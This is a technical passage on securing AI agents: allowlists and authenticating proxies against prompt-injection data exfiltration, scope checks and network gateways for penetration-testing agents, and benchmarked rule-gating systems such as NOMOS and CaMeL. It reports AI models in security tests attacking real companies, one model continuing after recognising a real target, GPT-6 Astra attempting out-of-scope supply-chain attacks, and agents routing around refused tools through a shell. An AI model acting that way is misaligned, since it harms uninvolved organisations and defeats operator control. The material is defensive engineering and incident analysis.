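Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, saying it concerned model safety and was out of scope. Five days later, the company said that closing it had been a mistake and that such flaws were in scope. But the channel stayed open, so Cowork had it from the start.

After PromptArmor's disclosure, Anthropic said it would update Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer that runs the agent's code (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) describes the completed fix. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations,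 but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" because an attacker can use every function that a permitted domain offers.

It is less clear whether the chat app's sandbox has been fixed. Anthropic's account describes the proxy only for Cowork. Luz wrote in March that the company had fixed the prompt injection he reported and was still addressing the other issues, and Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* had the same wording in July. A later Oasis Security report, *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, describes the upload channel as still usable and announces a fix only for a different flaw. None of these sources reports a fix for the sandbox.

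Users can close this route by turning off the sandbox's network access, which Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes as the most secure setting. As of May 2026, network access was on by default for individual users and off for Enterprise customers. The page gave conflicting defaults for the Team plan. Turning off network access does not affect connections to MCP servers, which an organisation has to review separately.

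### Permitting less than a whole host

A host allowlist *H* accepts every request *r* for which host(*r*) ∈ *H*. A narrower rule also tests the account, the path and the operation. Suppose an agent's code needs to send prompts to Anthropic's API but never needs to store files there:

| Request to `api.anthropic.com` | Host only | Host and account | Host, account and operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with the session's own token | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
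| File upload, with the session's own token | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| File upload, with a stranger's key | Accepted | Refused | Refused |

All three rules are complete for this task, but only the last is sound. The middle rule is enough to stop the attacks on Claude, because a file in the user's own account does not reach a stranger.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy sees the name of the host but not the path or the credential. To enforce a narrower rule, the proxy has to decrypt the request:

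1. The sandbox's operator installs a certificate that makes programs inside accept the proxy in place of the real server.
2. A program connects to the proxy and sends its request.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it.
4. If the request passes, the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the real server and forwards it.

The check in step 3 might look like this:

```python
PERMITTED = {("POST", "/v1/messages")}

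def forward(request, session):
    if request.host != "api.anthropic.com":
        return refuse("host is not on the list")
    if find_credentials(request) != [session.token]:
        return refuse("credential is not this session's")
    if (request.method, request.path) not in PERMITTED:
        return refuse("operation is not on the list")
    return send(request)
```

`find_credentials` has to check every place the service accepts a credential, which may include several headers and the URL. If it reads one header and the service uses another, a request with the right token in the first and an outsider's key in the second could pass the proxy's check, and the service would use the outsider's key.

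A proxy can also supply the credential. The program sends its request without one, and the proxy removes any credential it finds and adds the correct one. An upload with an attacker's key would then go to the user's own account. This also keeps the secret out of the sandbox, where injected text could get the agent to read it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Cloud environments* says that Claude Code's cloud sessions put configured values into environment variables, which nearly any command Claude runs can read.

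Anthropic put Cowork's proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. However, code with administrator rights in the machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. The fix is also new software written by Anthropic, which notes that its custom allowlist proxy failed while the standard sandboxing components did not.

An account check does not prevent leaks if the user's own account can publish publicly. For example, an agent with a user's GitHub login can put private files in a public repository without an outsider's key. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, which covers the Claude Science product, notes that its GitHub entries are used for `git push`, which uploads code, as well as `git clone` and `git fetch`, which download it.

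A proxy can distinguish Git downloads from uploads by the URL path, which names the repository and ends in `git-upload-pack` for a download or `git-receive-pack` for an upload. (The names describe the transfer from the server's side.) A rule based on the path can permit downloads from anywhere and uploads only to the user's own private repositories. Allowing only GET requests would block downloads too, because Git also uses POST for them.

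### Reviewing an entry

Five questions cover the ways these entries failed. Starting with whether the entry is needed saves work, because the other four don't apply if it is deleted.

Whether an allowlist entry can be removed depends on whether the task needs that host. Salesforce had no use for the expired domain on its allowlist. Cowork cannot work without Anthropic's API, so Anthropic had to narrow that entry instead of removing it. The proxy's log shows which hosts the agent contacts and which it has not used for months.

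The reviewer should be able to name the organisation that registered the domain. PromptArmor advises against allowlisting a personal site for an agent that handles sensitive data, unless the site's owner has a long-standing good reputation.

Ownership of an allowed domain can lapse because registrations run for a fixed term. A script can look up the expiry date, and for `my-salesforce-cms.com` it would have found no current registration. If a stranger has registered a lapsed domain, its creation date will be later than the date of the allowlist entry. Comparing these dates doesn't catch a domain that was sold, because a sale keeps the original creation date. An outsider can also take over a subdomain while the parent domain is still registered, if the subdomain points to a rented cloud server that its owner has given up and someone else can claim.

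To find out who else can store or read data at an allowed destination, the reviewer can open a second account with the service, write a harmless file to it from the sandbox and see whether it arrives. Services that seem unimportant need checking too. Luz found that the sandbox's list included companies that collect usage reports, which usually accept data from anyone who holds a customer's key.

An allowed destination may forward requests to a site that isn't on the list. OpenAI objected to domain lists partly because of redirects, and Luz found an address on `claude.com` that redirected to any site on the web. Google's advertising system compared only host names, so it accepted an advertisement that displayed `claude.com` and led somewhere else. Oasis Security says Anthropic has since dealt with this. A tool can recheck the host after a redirect, but it can't detect an allowed service using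 its own machines to fetch another page. Cowork's proxy therefore blocks the headers that would make Anthropic's API fetch pages this way.

The answers suggest a narrower rule for many common entries. The last four examples come from PromptArmor's list of domains that companies often permit:

| Entry | How an outsider could use it | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| `*.my-salesforce-cms.com` | Register the expired domain | Delete the entry |
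| `api.anthropic.com` | Receive uploads in their own account | Accept only the session's token |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Read a package that the agent publishes | Permit downloads only |
| `github.com` | Read a public repository | Permit uploads only to named private repositories |
| `docs.google.com` | Receive answers to a form | Permit only the paths of named documents |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | Rent storage under the same domain | Name the exact storage area |

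The Amazon entry needs particular care because a cloud provider, unlike most domain owners, creates subdomains for any paying customer. Read-only access does not solve this, since customers can log the addresses requested from their storage. Even an exact host name may be too broad, because some Amazon addresses put the name of the storage area in the path rather than the host name.

### Entries that expire

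Ownership and services change after a review, so each entry should also have an end date. A record for `fetch_paper` could look like this:

```yaml
host: papers.example
purpose: download papers as PDFs
owner: Example Archive
permitted: GET /pdf/*
credential: none
reviewed: 2026-09-01
remove_after: 2026-12-01
```

If nobody renews the entry by 1 December, the tool stops accepting the host. The complaints that follow are inconvenient but prompt the review. An entry without an end date can become dangerous without any visible effect, as Salesforce's did. Three months is a reasonable interval for a host that handles sensitive data, but a domain can still change owners the day after a review, so the script that checks registrations should run daily. It needs no human work unless something has changed.

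The review must also cover every place where someone can add a host. In Claude Science, a company that sets up its own mirror of a package service can have the public hosts removed from the allowlist. Anthropic notes that a member can add a removed host back in the network settings, and that an administrator's list of allowed domains overrides the removal.

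## Security-testing agents and shell access

In a penetration test, a company hires people to attack its own systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. Both sides agree in writing on what the testers may attack. The agreement usually names domains, ranges of network addresses, systems to leave alone, and the dates when testing is allowed. Attacking a system outside that scope by mistake is more serious than fetching the wrong page with `fetch_paper`, because attacking a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in many countries.

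### A list of permitted targets

Suppose an agent has a tool that scans machines for weaknesses, and its operator has turned the written agreement into this record:

```yaml
domains:  [client.example]
ranges:   [203.0.113.0/28]
excluded: [203.0.113.9]          # the payment system
start:    2026-11-02 09:00 UTC
end:      2026-11-06 17:00 UTC
```

The range `203.0.113.0/28` leaves 4 of the 32 bits free, so it holds 2⁴ = 16 addresses, from `203.0.113.0` to `203.0.113.15`. The next address, `203.0.113.16`, may belong to another company.

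The tool can check each request like this:

```python
def scan(target, scope):
    if not scope.start <= clock() < scope.end:
        return refuse("the test is not running")
    if is_name(target) and not name_listed(target, scope.domains):
        return refuse("name is not on the list")
    ips = all_addresses(target)   # one lookup, or every address in a range
    if not ips:
        return refuse("target has no address")
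    for ip in ips:
        if not in_ranges(ip, scope.ranges) or ip in scope.excluded:
            return refuse("target includes an address out of scope")
    return run_scanner(ips, stop_at=scope.end)
```

| Request | Addresses it stands for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `203.0.113.5` | One, in the range | Accepted |
| `203.0.113.16` | One, just outside the range | Refused |
| `203.0.113.0/27` | 32, half of them outside the range | Refused |
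| `203.0.113.9` | The payment system | Refused |
| `www.client.example` | `203.0.113.5` | Accepted |
| `shop.client.example` | `198.51.100.7` | Refused |

Scanners often accept whole ranges as targets, so the code has to check every address in the range. If it checked only the first address of `203.0.113.0/27`, it would let the agent scan 16 machines that the agreement doesn't cover. The code also refuses `203.0.113.0/28`, because that range includes the payment system. An operator can instead have the tool drop the excluded address and scan the other 15.

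The last row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. The client owns the name `shop.client.example`, which is on the list, but the shop runs on a hosting company's machine. The client cannot give permission to attack that machine, and other customers' shops may run on it too. A tool that checked only names would scan the machine anyway. If the hosting company agrees to the test, the operator can add `198.51.100.7` for that name alone. The operator should confirm the address again on the day of the test, since hosting companies reassign addresses between customers.

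Exclusions form a denylist inside an allowlist. If the operator forgets one, the agent may disrupt a system the client wanted left alone, but it still can't reach anyone else's systems. An exclusion should list the host's IP address as well as its name, because an agent that may not scan `pay.client.example` could otherwise scan the same host at `203.0.113.9`.

Scanners also find new targets as they work, for example in links on a page or names in a security certificate. Each target must pass the same check before the scanner contacts it. As with any other allowlist, the agent must not be able to change the record.

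### Tests that reached real companies

AI developers run similar exercises to measure how well their models can attack computers. In a capture-the-flag test, the model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face. Three other developers then disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during such tests. Those three cases all involved test environments from Irregular, which runs security evaluations for AI developers.

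| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | Models | Organisations entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | 3 |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1 |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini | 3 |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that led to the three incidents, or about one run in 23,500. The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The prompt also put no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text.

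In one of the scenarios, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, as also happened in Google's case. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular attributed the overlap to human error and said some test environments had internet access by accident. Google said Gemini had mistaken the three companies for authorised targets in a test in May.

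Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave Meta's model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular called it the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta asking about its containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

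Where the names matched, the problem resembles the `shop.client.example` case, because a name from the test led to a machine outside it. In one of Anthropic's other two incidents, Claude could not reach its intended target and searched the internet for others. In the other, it published a harmful software package on a real public registry, and an unrelated security company's machine installed it. A simulated network has its own address range, which does not include real companies' websites or public registries. An address check would therefore have refused these connections whether or not a name matched, provided every connection went through it. Test designers can also prevent name matches by giving fictional companies domain names that end in `.example` or `.test`, which nobody can register.

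Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet before the evaluation and watching the logs while it ran would have helped to reveal the open connection sooner. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It then promised to monitor transcripts more widely and check the companies it works with more strictly. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said the company had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Irregular says it has fixed the known problems and added safeguards.

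The fix may have come late, since Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and CyberScoop dates a similar incident with OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment to 29 July.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Google says its own case was not misalignment. That is fair for runs in which the prompt was false, but the models' later behaviour varied. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 suspected the same but then convinced itself otherwise. Anthropic's research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and according to Google, so did Gemini in all three cases. Even these models stopped only after they had gained access, whereas a check on the target runs before the tool connects.

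### Relying on the model to observe scope

Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has since collected some evidence on how much such explanations help.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident AISI had in July 2026 while running a cyber test with seven models. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI also found that errors in some prompts made the task look impossible without leaving the intended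 scope. Some agents broke the limits even with correct instructions.

Incidents like this don't give a reliable rate, because AISI had not designed the test to measure one. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, built a simulation for AISI to measure that rate. They put models in the middle of a difficult security test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks that were in scope, which did not include the public internet. The researchers counted how often a model attempted a supply-chain attack, which here meant trying to plant malicious code in public software that the target used.

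GPT-6 Astra reached that stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Several conditions affect how to read these figures:

- No real system was at risk. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, played the part of every tool and website.
- The researchers switched off the classifiers with which OpenAI normally blocks such activity. They expect that these would have stopped much of it.
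- They used 100 scenarios, written to be likely to provoke the behaviour, and ran each one five times with a limit of 200 turns. GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios.
- Some runs ended at an earlier stage because the model ran out of turns, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.
- Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. The researchers regard this as the main limitation.

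The limit on turns also makes the models harder to compare, because the rates measure both skill and willingness to leave the scope. A less skilled model that was equally willing would get stuck earlier and score lower.

The most useful result for a tool's developer is that adding one sentence to the prompt greatly reduced how often Astra acted on targets outside the scope. In the ten scenarios where it had done this most often, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," the count fell to 4 of 49. This supports Anthropic's view that its own prompts should have been clearer. But 4 of 49 is still 8%, and with so few runs the true rate for these scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

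Misunderstanding was only part of the cause, so a clearer prompt would not have helped in every run. Astra sometimes classified a target as out of scope in its written reasoning and attacked it anyway. At other times it reasoned that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it or that no other route was left.

Asking for permission didn't work well either. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. Because a reply in the conversation leaves the model to decide what the operator meant, an operator who wants to approve new targets during a test should do so by editing the scope record, where the scanning tool can check it.

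OpenAI, however, says its own tests show that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in an earlier AISI study sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions in cyber tests, and that Sol attempted such actions in 12.6% of the tests.

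The same model went out of scope in 6%, 13% or 48% of cases, depending on the test. These figures may all be right, because the tests used different tasks and definitions. An operator can't use any of them to predict how often an agent will leave the scope of the next job, and in security testing a single failure can harm someone unconnected to the test.

### Why a refusal binds one tool

The check in `scan` applies only to `scan`. Security-testing agents nearly always have a shell as well, a program that runs typed commands. If `scan` refuses `198.51.100.7`, the agent can run another scanner on the same address from the shell. An agent doesn't need a hostile purpose to do this. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how Claude Code used its shell to download a page after the website rejected a request from its fetch tool, although nobody had told it to. A competent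 programmer would work around a broken tool in the same way, and an agent can easily treat a deliberate refusal as if the tool were broken.

A developer might try to put the same scope check in front of the shell, with a filter that reads each command and looks for forbidden targets. This is much harder than checking the argument of `scan`, because a shell accepts a whole programming language. Consider two harmless-looking commands:

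```bash
scanner "$(cat targets.txt)"
python3 test_site.py
```

Neither line contains an address. The shell replaces the part in brackets on the first line with the contents of `targets.txt`, so the target depends on what that file contains when the command runs. The second line starts a program that could connect to anything. A filter could open both files, but the program might calculate an address or read one from a web page.

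No filter can decide for every script whether it will ever contact a given address, for the same reason that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. A filter that blocks every script that would contact a forbidden address must therefore also block some harmless ones. In practice it would have to block most of them, including the small programs that make a shell useful.

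Many filters aren't sound even for short commands. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Adversa AI, which found the command filters inadequate in 10 of the 11 agents it examined. The filters compared the text of a command with forbidden patterns, but the shell rewrites a command before running it, so the filter and the shell could interpret the same line differently. The host checks that used a different parser from the download function had the same fault. One agent, Continue, blocked all the methods in the survey, but this doesn't rule out the existence of other methods.

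### Removing the shell

An operator can prevent this by not giving the agent a shell. NVIDIA advises developers to avoid command-line tools wherever possible and treats the ability to run arbitrary code as the most serious risk in an agent that outsiders can reach. An agent whose only tools are `scan` and one for writing reports cannot scan a target that `scan` refuses.

NVIDIA's testers warn that an agent with a file-writing tool can often get code to run without a shell, by changing a settings file that another program later executes. The report tool should therefore write only to a folder whose files are never executed.

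Withholding the shell is too restrictive for many security tests. Testers adapt their methods to what they find and often write a short program to test a particular weakness. An agent without a shell can run a standard scan and describe the results, but it cannot do much of the work a client would pay a human tester for. Coding agents have the same problem because they have to run the code they write.

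### Enforcing scope outside the agent

If the agent keeps its shell, the operating system and the network have to enforce the scope. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness can inspect a command before it starts, but can't see or control what another program does once the command has launched it. A rule in the operating system applies to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

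NVIDIA's testers consider three such controls mandatory for agents of this kind:

- The sandbox blocks network connections except to known destinations.
- It blocks writing to files outside the agent's working folder.
- It blocks changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. Even a user's approval should not let the agent change them. A person has to make the edit by hand.

For the example test, the network rules could be very short. A gateway between the sandbox and the internet reads them from the top and applies the first one that matches:

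```
refuse   203.0.113.9
permit   203.0.113.0/28
refuse   everything else
```

The gateway blocks `203.0.113.16` and the hosting company's machine even if the connection comes from a program the agent just wrote. The gateway should run outside the agent's machine, because scanners often need administrator rights, and an agent with those rights could change a local firewall. A timer on the gateway can remove the second rule when the test ends.

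The agent also needs to look up domain names, and DNS lookups can carry data out. NVIDIA recommends allowing them only through designated servers. In this test, one DNS server that answers only for `client.example` would be enough.

The check inside `scan` is still worth keeping because it can report that an address is out of scope. The gateway drops the connection without explanation, so the agent might spend an hour trying to find out why a machine doesn't respond.

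A gateway cannot enforce everything in the agreement. It filters traffic by address, so if two websites share a machine and only one is in scope, it must allow both or block both, unless a proxy also inspects the requests. If the agent gains control of one of the client's machines, it can run commands there, and connections from that machine don't pass through the tester's gateway. The client would have to restrict that machine's outgoing traffic as well.

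### What enforcement costs

Strict network rules block legitimate work. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. An operator who removes that access has to install the tools beforehand or provide a download-only server. Tests also become less realistic, since a real attacker would have full internet access. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk. After its incident, AISI chose to build detailed network controls into its simulated networks, as it already had in all its other evaluations. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

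NVIDIA recommends that a user approve each connection that would break the rules, and warns against letting one approval cover later ones. But it notes that people who see many such requests start approving them without reading. It therefore recommends dividing actions into levels. The organisation blocks access to the most sensitive files, and users can't override the block. The agent works freely in its own folder, apart from configuration files, and can carry out a few listed operations elsewhere. Everything else needs approval. This keeps requests rare if the list suits the work, but getting the list right takes some trial and error. In a penetration test, the person running the agent shouldn't be able to approve a new target, because only the target's owner can do that.

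When NVIDIA's testers attacked agents that had strict limits on outgoing connections, they had to do everything through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

Network enforcement also depends on correct setup, which was missing in the evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and Google. AISI ran a later test of two Astra models without internet access, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error still gave the models more access inside the simulated network than the researchers had intended.

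An operator can catch many such errors by testing the boundary before the agent starts. From a shell in the sandbox, the operator connects to a permitted address, which should work, and then to a public server, which should fail. The operator should own that server, because if the rules are wrong, a test against `203.0.113.16` would reach the neighbour they were meant to protect.

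## Experiments with rules on tool arguments

The scope record for `scan` is one example of a more general design in which code, often called a gate, checks the values in a tool call against rules before the call runs. Typical rules require an email's recipient to be in the address book or a path to be in a particular folder. A schema can't express either rule, because both depend on facts outside the call. Three papers from 2026 measured how many attacks such gates stop and how much legitimate work they block.

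### A rule for fetch_paper

With only its host list, `fetch_paper` will download any paper in the archive, including one that an attacker uploaded and that injected text recommends. A gate can narrow the choice to papers that the user linked or the archive's search tool returned:

```python
def known_paper(url, facts):
    return canonical(url) in facts.user_links | facts.search_results

RULES = {"fetch_paper": {"url": known_paper}}

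def gate(tool, arguments, facts):
    if tool not in RULES:
        return refuse("no rule covers this tool")
    for name, test in RULES[tool].items():
        if name not in arguments:
            return refuse(name + " is missing")
        if not test(arguments[name], facts):
            return refuse(name + " is not permitted")
    return run(tool, arguments)
```

The harness fills `facts` only from the user's messages and the search results, so the model's own text doesn't count, as with Anthropic's source rule. The attacker's paper passes only if it appears in the search results or the user links to it.

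The rule also blocks some work the user wants, such as fetching a cited work whose link appears only inside another paper.

### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measures both effects. Its four suites simulate banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and general office work. Each suite has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Within each suite, the benchmark pairs every task with every goal and hides an injection in data the agent will read. The banking suite has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs.

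After most runs, code checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the agent completed the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of pairs of user task and attacker goal in which the attacker succeeded. Utility is the share of user tasks completed, measured with or without an attack. A gate that stops attacks by refusing nearly everything has low utility.

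Some papers instead report the share of attacks blocked, counting only attacks that succeed without the defence. If the attack success rate is *a* without the defence and *b* with it, the share blocked is roughly 1 − *b*/*a*. For example, a fall from 46.5% to 5.6% means the defence blocked about 88% of those attacks.

In AgentDojo's user tasks, the agent often has to get the most sensitive value from a file, as in "read payments.txt and pay the bill". Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent-Sentry* that real users would usually give at least one such detail themselves. Rules that trust only values the user named therefore tend to look more disruptive on AgentDojo than they might be in practice.

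### Results that follow from the design

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports 4,500 trials, designed for the paper, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trials consisted of 3,750 attacks from five families and 750 benign requests, spread over five defence conditions. Attacks succeeded in 18.5% of trials without a defence and in 0.0% under full enforcement, where the 95% interval had an upper bound of 0.5%.

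These trials did not test argument values. The software labelled each instruction by its source and blocked those with the wrong label before calling the model. The model's behaviour therefore could not change the result, so the interval is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against a real attacker. Full enforcement also blocked every benign privileged request that came from a user or a tool, so its zero result is partly due to indiscriminate blocking.

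A separate experiment in the paper did test an argument. The software issued a token that permitted deletions in one folder, and a gate compared that folder with the path in the model's call. The model never saw the token. Of the 1,350 trials, 750 presented forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned records, which the software rejected before any model ran. In the other 600 a model chose its own arguments:

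| What the model tried to delete | Result |
|---|---|
| A path plainly outside the folder (28 attempts) | All refused |
| A path that left the folder through `..` (21 attempts) | All refused |
| A path through a symbolic link to the outside (34 attempts) | All refused |
| A file inside the folder, because hostile text asked for it | Deleted in 31 of 42 trials |
| A file inside the folder, with the owner's approval | Deleted in 120 of 150 trials |

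According to the paper, the refusals are deterministic by construction, so they show that the code works as designed but do not estimate its resistance to attackers who adapt. The experiment adds evidence that the code handles paths that models produce in practice. This was worth testing because an earlier version of the gate compared paths only as text and would have allowed all 34 attempts through the link.

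The 31 induced deletions measured in the experiment show the limit of the rule. The gate checked which folder the file was in, but could not check whether the user wanted it deleted.

Claude accounted for 25 of the 30 failures on approved deletions, largely because the test cut off its output at 500 tokens. Most of the 30 failures were not refusals. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the three models together succeeded in 144 of 150 trials.

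### Who writes the rules

Progent, a system from 2025, lets developers write rules about tool names and arguments, then checks every call against them in code. A model can also generate the rules from the user's request. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites Progent's own results on AgentDojo. Hand-written rules reduced attack success from 39.9% to 0%. Generated rules reduced it to 1.0%, while utility fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

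When Yu and colleagues ran the generated version on the banking suite with a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6% and utility without an attack fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 remaining successful attacks came from two tasks, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". A request like that doesn't name the account, so a rule generated from it can't specify who should receive the money.

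CaMeL, also from 2025, changes the agent itself so that it plans the steps of a task from the user's request. Untrusted data therefore cannot alter the program the agent runs, and CaMeL also checks permissions at each tool call. In its main reported result, it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Across six model configurations, the drop in tasks solved ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points, and for some models no attacks succeeded.

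CaMeL did worse in later tests. Sequeira and colleagues found that it blocked 99.3% of attacks but had a utility of only 31.0% on tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. It took about 27 seconds per run, roughly six times as long as Progent. They also cite a finding from AgentDyn that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's open-ended tasks, which require the agent to change its plan as it reads.

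The two 2026 systems get their rules elsewhere. Agent-Sentry derives them from earlier runs of the agent, and NOMOS has a model translate an organisation's written policy once, before the agent starts work. For `fetch_paper`, each source of rules has its own typical mistake:

| Source of the rule | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | Lists the archive's host | Nobody updates the list when the archive moves |
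| Earlier runs | Software lists the hosts that past fetches used | The gate refuses a legitimate host that is new |
| The user's request | A model writes a rule for one task | The request doesn't name the paper's address |
| A written policy | A model translates "fetch papers only from the archive" | The rule tests the wrong argument |

Rules compiled by a language model are not necessarily worse than hand-written ones. Yu and colleagues compared the two on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers under a written policy. Agents completed 47.6% of tasks with 10 rules compiled by Gemma, 46.4% with rules compiled by a larger commercial model and 42.8% with 16 hand-written rules. Because there were just 50 tasks, the researchers claim only that the compiled rules were not significantly worse.

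### Which values belong on a list

Agent-Sentry checks a call in up to three stages. A classifier first examines the order of the agent's calls and the source of each argument. If the result is unclear, the software consults an allowlist of values from earlier benign runs. A language model judges any call that is still unclear.

Each entry in the allowlist combines a tool, an argument and a value, such as `send_email`, `recipients` and a colleague's address. The list covers recipients, accounts, credentials, file references and product identifiers, because the same values recur. Sequeira and colleagues leave out web addresses and free text, such as the body of an email, because these change with almost every call.

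For `fetch_paper`, a developer can still list the host, which is the same for every paper, but free text rarely has a stable part like that. In Agent-Sentry, a call such as `post_webpage(url, content)` has no argument that the list can check, so the language model decides if the classifier is unsure. The system also evaluates only tools with outside effects, such as sending an email. It would presumably treat `fetch_paper` as read-only and let it run unchecked, even though a web request can carry private data.

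A value on an allowlist can still be wrong for a particular call. In one of the test suites, users sometimes ask the agent to email Lily White, and injections also tell it to email her. An allowlist that includes her address lets the injected emails through, while one that excludes it blocks emails that users asked for. Agent-Sentry therefore accepts a listed value only if it also comes from a trusted source. Otherwise, it has the language model compare the call with the user's request.

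Of 5,380 recorded runs, the allowlist decided only 0.8% when the first stage used a trained classifier and 15% when that stage used hand-defined patterns. The system's overall scores are therefore weak evidence of how well allowlists of values work.

### Rules that read a missing argument

NOMOS has a model read each clause of a policy five times and propose rules, then keeps the rules that appear in most of the readings. Ordinary code then checks for rules that cannot work. For example, one clause required the agent to authenticate customers first, and the model turned it into a rule that also blocked the authentication tools.

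Another common defect is a rule that reads an argument the tool doesn't have. Suppose `send_email` has an argument called `recipients`, but the rule looks for `recipient`. What happens next depends on how the rule deals with a missing value:

```python
def precondition(arguments, known):    # allow only known recipients
    return arguments.get("recipient") in known

def prohibition(arguments, known):     # refuse only unknown recipients
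    recipient = arguments.get("recipient")
    return recipient is None or recipient in known
```

Both functions give the same answers when the argument name is correct. If the name is wrong, `precondition` refuses every email and `prohibition` allows every email. As with a gap in a denylist, nobody is likely to notice that `prohibition` has stopped working.

In the AgentDojo experiments, Yu and colleagues found that prohibitions on `recipient` covered several tools without that argument and never refused a call. In the Slack suite, all 15 successful attacks went through such a gap. In the workspace suite, five of the six links between rules and tools were inactive, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% for an agent with no defence.

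To find this defect, code only has to compare the argument names in each rule with those in the tool's schema. NOMOS then replaces the faulty test with a broader one that reads whichever argument specifies the target. After this repair, no attack in the Slack suite succeeded, but utility fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### Refused legitimate calls

The final NOMOS rules had very different costs in the four AgentDojo suites:

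| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, NOMOS | Utility, no defence | Utility, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (288 attack runs) | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (105) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel (140) | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (560) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

These results are for agents running on Gemma, and the utility figures come from runs without an attack. The differences for banking and travel could be due to chance, given the small number of tasks. Four of the five successes in the travel suite only required the agent to recommend a hotel in its answer, so there was no tool call to refuse.

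Yu and colleagues attribute the Slack result to how often honest tasks use a target that the agent found by reading. When a user asks the agent to act on a link in a message, the user has not named that link, so a rule based on what the user named treats it the same as a link in an injection. In banking, most users name the recipient or have paid them before, so the same kind of rule does less damage. It still blocked payment of a genuine bill when the account number appeared only in the bill.

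Strict rules can also help an agent finish its work. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Task completion rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though this increase could be due to chance. A forbidden change to a booking makes the task fail, so refusing the change gives the agent another chance to complete it.

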